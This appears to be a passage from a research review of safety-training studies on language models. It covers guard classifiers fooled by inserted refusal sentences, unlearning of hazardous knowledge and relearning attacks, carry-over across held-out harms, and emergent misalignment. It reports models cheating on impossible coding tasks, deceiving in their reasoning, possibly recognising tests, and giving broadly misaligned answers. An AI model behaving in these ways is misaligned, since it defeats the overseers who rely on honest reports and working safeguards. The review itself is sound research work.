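The controls make this convincing evidence that WildGuard and GuardReasoner responded to the refusal itself. More complete refusals also had more effect. The first two words of one refusal sentence changed WildGuard's verdict on 4.6% of the answers, and the whole sentence changed it on 21.4%. The makers of Aegis2 had added 5,200 harmless answers that included other kinds of response, such as explaining the harm or offering different help. This variety probably weakened the link between refusal language and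 safety, but the guards also differ in other ways.

The 114 counterexamples in GR-Train didn't prevent the error. They may have reduced it, since the GuardReasoner models did better than WildGuard, but those models also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Only a comparison of the same guard trained with and without the 114 examples could separate the two effects.

Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. In three families with a small and a large version, the small one's error rate was 6 to 7 percentage points higher on average, across two test sets and three positions for the inserted sentence. Mistaking harmful answers for refusals does not fully explain the errors. Five of the guards also classify whether an answer is a refusal, and when an inserted sentence made them miss the harm, that classification changed in only 19% to 66% of cases.

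Feng and colleagues removed much of the error without retraining the guards. In each of seven guards, they switched off a small set of internal components that contributed to the error, at most 8.6% of those they examined. The average error rate for sentences at the start of an answer fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards still recognized genuine refusals nearly as well as before. They chose the components using only sentences at the start, but errors from sentences in the middle and at the end fell too. The guards had therefore learned a partly general but wrong rule about refusal language.

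### Does less sycophancy make refusals hold?

Users can also press a model for an answer without rewording the request. A less sycophantic model, one less inclined to agree excessively with the user, might resist this pressure better. If so, developers could strengthen refusals without an example of every harm. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this idea on three Qwen3.5 base models, using training data with no examples meant to teach refusal.

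The researchers first identified an internal feature that was more active in sycophantic answers than in independent ones. They then trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones while adding the feature's activation. This already made sycophantic answers more likely, so the weights needed to change less to fit the data. After training, they removed the added activation, and the models were less sycophantic than models trained normally on the same data.

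The models hardly improved at refusing plain harmful requests. In the largest model, one setting cut sycophantic answers to 400 test prompts from 345 to 131, but refusals of 296 harmful requests rose only from 237 to 242. In the smallest, sycophantic answers fell by 43 percentage points, but refusals also fell, by 7 points. The largest model's small gain may have had nothing to do with sycophancy, because adding randomly chosen features sometimes increased refusals just as much.

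The researchers then added a few sentences to each harmful request, urging the model to answer and appealing to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. They used stronger settings for this test. The table shows the share of requests that each model refused.

| Model and test | Original model | After sycophancy training | After the same training with the added feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, plain request | 41.9% | 41.9% | 75.7% |
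| 2B, with pressure | 65.2% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| 9B, plain request | 87.2% | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| 9B, with pressure | 90.9% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
| 35B, plain request | 88.9% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| 35B, with pressure | 91.9% | 64.2% | 90.5% |

Training on sycophantic answers weakened refusals under pressure in all three models, and the added feature restored about 95% of the loss in the largest model and 57% in the 9B model. Neither model ended above its original level, so the method mainly repaired damage from the experiment's own training. The original models refused more often under pressure than without it, perhaps because the pleading made the requests look more suspicious.

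The smallest model did improve on its original level, but its results depended heavily on the strength setting. Its refusals of plain requests fell by 7 points at one strength and rose by 34 points at twice that strength. Wang and colleagues compared the feature with random features only on plain requests, so the recovery under pressure may not be specific to sycophancy. They also added text to the harmful requests without rewording them, so they did not test whether a less sycophantic model would refuse reworded requests more reliably.

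## What does unlearning reveal about how a model holds hazardous knowledge?

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows specific knowledge or behaviour. Developers use it to remove private, copyrighted or hazardous material without retraining the whole model, but it can also help show how the model held that material. Suppose a model has learned that Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father, and researchers train it to stop completing one sentence that states this. If the model then fails on every other wording, it probably held the fact in one form that all the wordings shared. If a rewording still gets the answer, either the model held the fact in several forms or the training hid the fact without removing it.

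A model will also fail on every wording of a question if unlearning has ruined its general abilities, so researchers need to check its other knowledge as well as its answers to reworded questions. They can also run a relearning test, which retrains the model briefly and measures how quickly the removed knowledge returns.

### Three ways to unlearn

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, set out the objectives of the main methods. Each method adjusts the model's weights step by step to lower a loss computed on a forget set *D*, the texts the model should no longer know. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training:

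$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(x)]$$

Here *π_θ(x)* is the probability that the model with weights *θ* gives to text *x*, so lowering the loss makes the text less likely. Because a log probability has no lower limit, gradient ascent can keep damaging the model long after the text has become very unlikely.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as a collection of bad answers and compares the model with its original version, whose probabilities are *π*_ref:

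$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how quickly the pressure fades. Differentiating this loss gives the gradient ascent update for each text, multiplied by a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(x)^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^\beta}$$

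The weight starts at 1. With *β* = 1, it falls to 0.2 once the text is a ninth as likely as it was originally, so the method mostly stops training on texts it has already suppressed.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\left[\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right]$$

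For each token *t* of a hazardous text, this pushes the activations *h(t)* at one layer towards a fixed random vector *u*, scaled by *c*. A second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. Developers often add a similar term to the other two methods to protect the rest of the model's knowledge.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, describe the random vector as noise that obscures the model's access to its knowledge. They tested a variant that adds a vector to the original activations, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. With a random vector, Zephyr-7B's score on biology and cybersecurity fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. A vector associated with truthfulness lowered the WMDP score nearly as far, to 28.2%,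 and also made the model's answers more truthful on a separate test. Two such different vectors are more likely to have similar effects on WMDP if the method blocks access to the facts than if it deletes them, but the experiment did not check whether the facts remained.

### Learning a fact from several wordings

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether the way a model learns a fact affects how easily researchers can remove it. They used facts about invented people, which the models could not already know. Their first dataset, Eval-DU+, has 862 facts about 100 people, and they tried to remove 100 of these facts. The second, TOFU+, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors, and they tried to remove everything about two authors. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B on the first dataset and Llama2-7B on the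 second. One version of each model learned every fact from a single description, and another from three paraphrases.

Training on paraphrases made the model's knowledge more general. When Llama2-7B had learned the Eval-DU+ facts from single descriptions, it gave the right answer an average probability of 0.95 in the training sentence but only 0.47 in a new wording. With paraphrases, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.68.

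The researchers then tried to remove the target facts by gradient ascent and by task vectors, a method that trains a copy of the model to overfit the target facts, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. As they increased the strength of unlearning, they measured how much the model retained of the target facts and of the facts it should keep, using wordings that had appeared in neither stage of training. They summarized the results as the area under a curve, where 0.5 means the model loses both kinds of fact at the same rate and a higher score means more selective removal.

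Across two versions of this score, models that had learned from paraphrases did at least as well as those that had not in 44 of 48 comparisons. On the original training wordings, they did so in 39 of 48. The gain was small. The score adjusted for each model's starting knowledge rose by about 0.03 on average, from about 0.6. The result fits the idea that varied wordings lead a model to hold a fact in a shared form, which unlearning can reach through any of those wordings. But the paraphrased data also contained more texts per fact, so variety was not the only difference.

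Facts that the models had learned from the same passage were hard to separate. When each training text was a short biography that mixed facts to remove with facts to keep, most scores on Eval-DU+ were close to 0.5. Removing everything about 12 people, and so whole biographies, raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.13. When the researchers instead wrote each fact as a separate sentence within the biography, the scores rose by 0.09 to 0.14. Texts about hazardous subjects usually contain much legitimate science, so unlearning would probably remove some of that too.

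### Rare facts and memorized examples

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, varied how often a model encountered each fact. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies. The biographies of one group of people appeared ten times as often as the others, reworded using templates. The models also learned to answer questions about half of the people. They then used questions about other people to make each model unlearn one detail, such as a person's employer. Finally, they tested each model with questions and with biographies that stopped just before the answer.

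In the smallest model, gradient ascent lowered the score on the questions below 20% for both frequent and rare people. But on completing biographies, the score was about 20 percentage points higher for the frequent group than for the rare one. Removal therefore carried over from questions to biographies, but less well for facts that appeared often in training. Models trained instead to answer "I don't know" learned to decline the questions but kept the facts, still scoring at least 98% on completing biographies.

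Krishnan and colleagues found the same advantage for rare facts in OLMo-7B, a model with public pretraining data. They used real questions about capitals, book authors and other subjects from Wikipedia, and the frequent facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, because the frequent biographies were harder to remove even though they came in more wordings. But Krishnan and colleagues compared frequent facts with rare ones and increased repetition and variety together, while Wu and colleagues gave all the facts in a model the same number of wordings and measured how selectively they could remove some of them. Variety may make a fact easier to target, and repetition may make it harder to erase, but neither study separates the two effects.

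Studies disagree about whether strongly memorized examples are harder to unlearn, and a rare fact isn't necessarily strongly memorized. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports that highly memorized images are typically harder for image classifiers to unlearn. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests this is because networks usually learn atypical images late, after many updates, so removing them may also take more steps. But *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) found that stronger memorization made unlearning easier, in a two-layer network and in tests with noisy inputs.

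The results for language models are no clearer. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024), memorization was only weakly related to the difficulty of unlearning when an example appeared once, and the relationship grew stronger with repetition. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports a failed attempt to detect memorized sentences in OLMo-2 1B by how strongly they resisted gradient ascent. With a control for how well the model already predicted each sentence, the method scored 0.54 on famous sentences, where 0.5 is chance. The difficulty of unlearning a refusal learned from an example seen once would therefore reveal little about whether the model had memorized it.

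### Does the knowledge come back?

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied 100 rounds of gradient ascent to the model Yi-6B to remove scientific abstracts and computer code. Its accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to 0%, and paraphrasing the prompts raised it only to 0.03%. Brief retraining on the removed material restored accuracy to 78.2%, and retraining on a tenth of it restored accuracy to 67.3%. The model's activations also returned almost to their original positions.

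Retraining on the removed material could teach it again, so the most informative result came from retraining on the same amount of unrelated text, which restored accuracy to 65.7%. But some of this recovery was probably the return of a general ability to predict scientific prose and code. Xu and colleagues class this case as a general collapse that retraining can reverse. In a slightly milder run, accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. The model could hardly do anything after unlearning, so its failure on the paraphrased prompts doesn't show that unlearning had removed one shared form of the knowledge.

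When Xu and colleagues changed the weights much more, the model did not regain the knowledge, but it did not regain its other abilities either. A more selective method came closer to lasting removal. It reduced accuracy on the target material from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on other material raised accuracy only to 46.9%. However, accuracy on the material to be kept also fell by about 10 points, and the researchers did not retrain this model on the target material.

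Xiao and colleagues used a better relearning test. They split each set of facts into parts of 80% and 20%, with as little information in common as possible, and made the model unlearn both. They then retrained it on the 80% and tested it on the 20%. If the model can answer questions about the 20% again, it probably still held those facts. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the 20%. The "Dates" column covers questions about when twentieth-century events happened.

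| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU, before → after retraining | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking, before → after retraining | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with two additions, before → after retraining | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions. With RMU or with MLP Breaking alone, most of the lost accuracy returned, so both had mainly hidden the facts.

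To explain this, Xiao and colleagues examined the directions in which the model's activations varied across the hazardous texts. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed these, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that retraining reverses in direction *k* is

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

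where *σ_k*² is the variance in that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Many texts share the dominant directions, so retraining on some facts can restore access to others.

The two additions keep unlearning away from these shared directions. One filters the weight updates, and the other removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the loss. With both, accuracy on the untrained facts stayed fairly close to guessing, while the MMLU score fell by at most 1.3 points from 65.1%. This is fairly good evidence that the method removed something, but Xiao and colleagues did not test whether other kinds of prompt could still draw out the facts.

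### Separating removal from hiding and damage

A low score after relearning can also mean that the model has collapsed, or that unlearning did nothing. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) separates these cases by testing related harmless knowledge as well as hazardous and general knowledge. It compares 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B and sorts them into four groups by how much each changed the sensitivity of the model's weights to each kind of text. The table gives one method from each group. The falls are percentages of the original accuracy, and the last column is in percentage points.

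| Method | Main internal change | Fall on hazardous questions | Fall on related harmless questions | Regained in relearning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | Almost none | None | None | Less than 1 point |
| RMU | Hazardous text somewhat more than related text | 48.4% | 27.9% | 27.4 points |
| Adaptive-RMU | Related text at least as much as hazardous text | 53.9% | 49.2% | 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent | General text too | 55.1% | 57.4% | At most 1.2 points |

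Gradient ascent had the best relearning figures, but it had damaged the whole model. None of the 11 methods tested for relearning clearly reduced hazardous knowledge while also sparing general ability and keeping the knowledge from returning. Ataee and Triantafillou warn that an internal change may mean the knowledge was removed, that it was suppressed, or that the model now reaches it by a new route. Which group a method falls into also depends on the model. RMU, for example, left almost no internal trace in Qwen3-32B.

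*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods suppress sensitive outputs but leave the underlying knowledge in the model's internal representations. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which unlearned models still revealed facts when researchers rephrased or translated the questions.

Newer methods differ in how well they work when questions are reworded. *TULIP* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's activations at the layers where the answer becomes readable. It remained effective on rephrased questions about invented authors, while the forgetting scores of NPO and a simplified version of NPO dropped sharply. This is probably because those two methods lower the probability of answers to the original questions, whereas TULIP acts on something that different wordings share. Storing the weights with only 4 bits each weakened TULIP's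 effect, so it had not fully erased the knowledge either.

The result also depends on how researchers combine scores across paraphrases, because an average can make unlearning look successful even if one paraphrase always recovers the answer. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) therefore scores each fact by the paraphrase that recovers the most. *Cascade* (2026) describes a test of 400 facts that uses five kinds of prompts, including indirect questions and partial clues. Even a wide range of prompts may miss another copy of a fact. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues suppress a small set of internal components linked to unsupported claims, but acknowledge that the model may represent the same knowledge elsewhere.

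### Models that never learned the material

Developers can also filter hazardous texts out of the data before pretraining. A filtered model shows how much training a model needs to acquire knowledge that was largely absent from its data. If an unlearned model acquires that knowledge with much less training, it had probably kept some of it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. This is strong evidence that those safeguards had left much of the knowledge in place. Harmless documents often contain a few unwanted passages, though, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that removing whole documents can discard too much good text. It proposes filtering individual tokens instead.

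Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a form of unlearning during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge and trained models with up to about a billion parameters. They removed the most medical fifth of the text and pretrained on the rest, taking one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 pretraining steps. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The results for the largest size follow.

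| Pretraining | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtered documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtered documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtered tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtered documents, with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million |

With gradient ascent during pretraining, the model took about 20 times as long to acquire the knowledge as with filtering alone, while RMU added little. Because the researchers applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, the table does not compare filtering with unlearning in a model trained on unfiltered data. The figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the two studies measured different things. A model may learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about a hazardous subject.

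In the same experiment, training against some examples also affected others. The gradient ascent steps used only part of the medical text, yet the models became worse at predicting other medical papers and answering medical questions. In the largest model, the loss on correct answers was 4.09 higher than in the unfiltered model for medicine, 0.59 higher for biology and 0.16 higher for general subjects. With filtering alone, the increases were 1.27, 0.44 and 0.03. The effect added by gradient ascent therefore spread widely within medicine and only slightly beyond it. But the gradient ascent steps used many medical documents, so this doesn't show that a few examples would have the same effect.

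### From facts to safe behaviour

Nearly all these experiments concern facts or skill in a subject, and a model may store a learned safety behaviour differently, because a refusal, unlike a fact, can answer thousands of different requests. A model can also learn to withhold a fact without losing it. In the "I don't know" experiment by Krishnan and colleagues, models declined to state facts that they could still supply in a biography. So even if a model holds a hazardous fact in one shared form, its refusals of requests for that fact may not depend on one shared rule.

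The stage at which a model learns something may also affect how quickly the model loses it. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models that handle images as well as text lost knowledge from fine-tuning much faster than knowledge from pretraining. Wu and colleagues' results on invented people may therefore not apply to hazardous knowledge, which mostly comes from pretraining. They may be a better guide to refusals, which models usually learn in fine-tuning and can lose after further training on harmless examples.

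Removing hazardous knowledge can also change how a model refuses, which is the behaviour researchers want to study. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports that models refuse more precisely when they retain more knowledge of the hazardous subject, perhaps because they need it to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. If a model's refusals got worse after unlearning, it might still have the habit of refusing but no longer recognize the harm. To study refusal separately, researchers would have to make the model unlearn a single safety example but keep its knowledge of the harm, then test it on other requests of the same kind.

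## Does training on some harms protect against harms missing from the data?

Researchers test this with held-out categories, kinds of harm that they remove from the safety data and use only for testing. In most of these experiments, the held-out harms were probably still present in the pretraining data.

### Early tests that left out privacy

For an early test, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, built a set of 2,000 safety images covering privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. They fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on 500 of these images and 5,000 ordinary examples. In one run they drew the 500 at random, and in another they first removed everything related to privacy. Even without the privacy images, the rate of unsafe answers about harmful privacy images fell to zero.

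The 500 examples may have only restored what Vicuna, the language model LLaVA is built on, had already learned about privacy, rather than teaching LLaVA to generalize from the other harms. Vicuna refused most harmful requests before training on images weakened those refusals.

Zong and colleagues also found a limit. When they used text-only safety data instead, the model refused every plain harmful request in AdvBench but still answered 85.1% of harmful questions about harmless images, compared with 87.5% before. With the full set of safety images, the figure was 0.9%. Leaving out images therefore removed nearly all the benefit on these questions, even though leaving out a kind of harm had made no measurable difference. Anthropic blamed a similar gap for Claude 4's failures as an agent.

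A later study that also left out privacy is less informative because it tested a filter for training data. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a reference model on harmful examples with no privacy cases. They used it to find and drop risky tokens from a dataset that did contain harmful privacy examples. A model trained on the filtered data gave harmful answers to 53.0% of the prompts in a public test, compared with 87.6% without the filter. The score combines 11 kinds of harm, so the filter may have worked well on the other harms and poorly on privacy.

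### Five hundred examples of a single harm

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, started from a model with no earlier safety training that new training could revive. They fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B on ordinary instructions. The resulting "helpful-only" model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 requests from HarmBench, a public safety test.

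To write the safety examples, the researchers first had this model answer a harmful prompt. A much larger model then criticized and rewrote the answer over several rounds, following one of four written constitutions. Each example paired the original prompt with the final answer. Three of the constitutions came from schools of ethics: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results; and virtue ethics, which centres on good character. The fourth described a subordinate that takes its goals from humans.

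For each constitution, the researchers trained three models on 1,000 examples each. Half of the examples were about ordinary helpfulness. The other half covered many kinds of harm for the "broad" model, only harassment for one "narrow" model, and only illegal acts for the other. The held-out categories were chemical and biological harm for the harassment models and misinformation for the illegal-acts models. Claude and Gemini screened 700 candidate prompts for each narrow set. They flagged two harassment prompts that touched on chemical or biological harm, and the researchers removed both. They flagged no illegal-acts prompts for misinformation.

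The table shows the share of answers that Claude judged harmful, with five answers per request. The helpful-only model's rates were 92.1% for all harms, 97.6% for chemical and biological harm, and 90.7% for misinformation.

| Harm tested | Safety examples | Consequentialist | Deontological | Virtue | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Broad | 7.8% | 6.3% | 4.4% | 15.8% |
| All | Harassment only | 18.5% | 22.8% | 22.0% | 35.8% |
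| All | Illegal acts only | 13.3% | 10.2% | 9.5% | 19.4% |
| Chemical and biological | Broad | 13.8% | 7.6% | 8.6% | 10.5% |
| Chemical and biological | Harassment only | 31.9% | 36.7% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| Misinformation | Broad | 5.2% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 24.1% |
| Misinformation | Illegal acts only | 24.4% | 15.2% | 13.3% | 28.9% |

The weakest narrow model, the subordinate one trained on harassment, still cut harmful answers by 56 percentage points overall. On the held-out categories, the narrow models achieved 60% to 78% of the improvement from broad training for chemical and biological harm, and 78% to 93% for misinformation. A model that had only memorized how to answer its harassment prompts would not have improved on chemical weapons. These results are strong evidence that safety training can carry over to other harms.

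The protection was far from complete, however. The harassment models still gave harmful answers to about a third or more of the chemical and biological requests, 2.3 to 5.2 times the broad models' rate. That failure rate is unacceptable for harms this grave. The broad models' data covered more kinds of harm and also included the tested harms, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of direct examples.

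How well the training carried over also depended on the harm it covered. The illegal-acts models gave harmful answers to only 4.8% to 14.3% of the chemical and biological requests, about as few as the broad models. Illegal acts are a more varied category than harassment and probably closer to chemical harm. The two categories may also have overlapped, because the researchers had screened the illegal-acts prompts only for misinformation. For example, they classed a question about where to buy party drugs as chemical or biological, though it would fit just as well under illegal acts.

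The choice of constitution also mattered, with the virtue model safest after broad training but the consequentialist model safest after harassment training. Del Pinal and colleagues argue from such reversals that developers should measure how well an approach carries over to unfamiliar harms, as well as how it does on familiar ones. The argument is reasonable, but they trained only one model for each combination, so some of the reversals could be chance differences between training runs. HarmBench also contains only harmful requests, so these results don't show how much over-refusal the training caused.

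### Rewarding good behaviour in one domain

OpenAI ran a related experiment with reinforcement learning on a much more capable model (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). A language model wrote conversations that tested 15 traits in 12 domains. The traits included truthfulness, willingness to accept correction, and caution about harm that can't be undone. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. In a health conversation, for example, a truthful model might have to correct an unsupported medical claim.

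The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mix alone, using the same amount of compute. In another run, the 5% contained only conversations about health, and they tested that model on other subjects.

| Conversations added | Outside evaluations | Improved | Significantly improved | Significantly worse | Average change |
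|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 points |
| Health only | 19, none about health | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 points |

Of the 53 differences, 20 were too small to distinguish from chance, as were 4 of the 19. These included the health-only model's rise from 0.840 to 0.877 on a test of general misalignment. The clearest gain was on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, where the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

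In one further run, the researchers left health and science out of the added conversations, and the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations. In another, they kept all the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. The model then improved significantly on none of ten representative evaluations, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. The benefit therefore came from rewarding the traits, not just from practice on difficult conversations.

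Some of the gain came from refusing more often. Across a set of alignment evaluations, the model trained on all 12 domains refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. In everyday chat, the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only cases in which neither model refused, and found higher scores on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110. Seven of those evaluations test traits that the training rewarded, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.061. The difference was almost zero on the tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning. The model seems to have improved on those two mainly by refusing more often, which may be the right response in some of the tests but is a narrower lesson than being honest.

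The model might also have learned to recognize tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts drawn from real use, which would be harder to recognize as tests. The model improved on 14 of these, but its average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points across all 53.

The harms in OpenAI's health-only experiment may also not have been fully held out. Del Pinal and colleagues knew everything their model had trained on after pretraining, but OpenAI doesn't publish its standard training mix, which may cover deception and cheating. Both models in the experiment trained on that mix, although the added conversations left out those harms. The experiment shows that rewarding good behaviour in health improves behaviour elsewhere, but not that it would do so if nothing else in training had dealt with deception.

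### When bad behaviour spreads

Narrow training can also make a model worse in general. Researchers discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, before they looked for its opposite. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

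Later experiments produced the effect with bad medical advice, with cheating on harmless tasks, and even with data in which each example looked innocent. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 such datasets and tested them on eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the same domain as the training data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject is therefore not enough to cause the effect, at least in their set-up.

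In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers contain no bad intent for a model to learn, so some of the misalignment may come from forgetting earlier safety training, as when fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals.

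Emergent misalignment matters for safety data because models could generalize from bad examples by the same process as from good ones. If a few hundred answers about harassment can make a model decline to help with poisons, a batch of badly written safety answers might worsen its behavior on unrelated subjects. A single mislabelled example is less worrying, since the original emergent misalignment experiment used thousands of examples that were all bad in the same way.

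Training on good behaviour may limit the spread of bad behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues took one model that had been through reinforcement learning that rewarded good traits and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned both to give bad medical advice. Both got worse at health questions. On the test of general misalignment, the first model's score fell by only 0.08, while the second's fell by 0.36. But the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the rewarded traits, since the second model had none.

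### A persona, an implied intent or the training process

Domingues and colleagues describe three competing explanations for why narrow training spreads. One is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona, a coherent character with its own values and habits. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer. Training it on sabotaged code may strengthen the kind of character who would write such code, which then shapes the model's answers on other topics. The same account would explain emergent alignment, because a character who refuses to help with harassment would probably also refuse to help with nerve gas.

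Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He gave the model identical answers after introductions that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal activations shows how it represents the speaker's character. In each of four unrelated domains, including code and sport, he found the few directions that captured most of this difference. The directions from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give less than 0.001. The model therefore already represented recklessness in largely the same way across these domains before anyone trained it on bad data.

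Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing these directions from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the directions can cause broad misalignment, but weaker evidence about why a narrow lesson spreads, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which left no narrow lesson to spread. He also studied only one model, which had already gone through post-training, so the shared representation may not have come from pretraining.

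Del Pinal and colleagues looked for personas in their safer models by asking the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Before safety training, the model agreed with 61% of the utilitarian statements (utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism) and 63% of the deontological ones. After training on harassment examples alone, the consequentialist model agreed with 84% of the utilitarian statements and 32% of the deontological ones, while the deontological model agreed with 35% and 96%. If safety training only brought out a generic good assistant, the four constitutions should have led to similar answers.

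Training on 500 answers about harassment changed what the models said about moral theory. None of the prompts raised this subject, but the answers did. The deontological answer to a request for ways to ruin a colleague's reputation mentions "inviolable dignity" and "categorical moral prohibitions". A model could learn to argue in these terms without taking on a character that acts on them. The results for the other two constitutions are weaker evidence. The helpful-only model already agreed with 93% of the virtue-ethics statements, which left little room for change. The broad subordinate model's agreement with statements about deferring to authority fell from 57% to 33%, mostly because it hedged.

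The second explanation is that a model responds to the intent behind its training data. The security-course experiment supports this, because the code stayed the same and only its apparent purpose changed. Nadaf's results are less clear. At the first training step, the flawed code pushed his model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational purpose. By the end of training, however, the flawed code had led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%, so the difference had disappeared or even reversed. Intent and persona are also hard to separate, since a model may infer from the data's apparent purpose which character would have written it.

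The third explanation is that training may make a model worse in general more easily than it makes it worse on one subject only. Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment mostly grew as models fitted the narrow data more closely. They tried several schedules for the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, but none produced a model that fitted the bad data equally well and stayed much better aligned elsewhere. The model's activations before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how it later scored on different questions. How misalignment spreads therefore depends partly on the model before fine-tuning, as the persona account would also predict.

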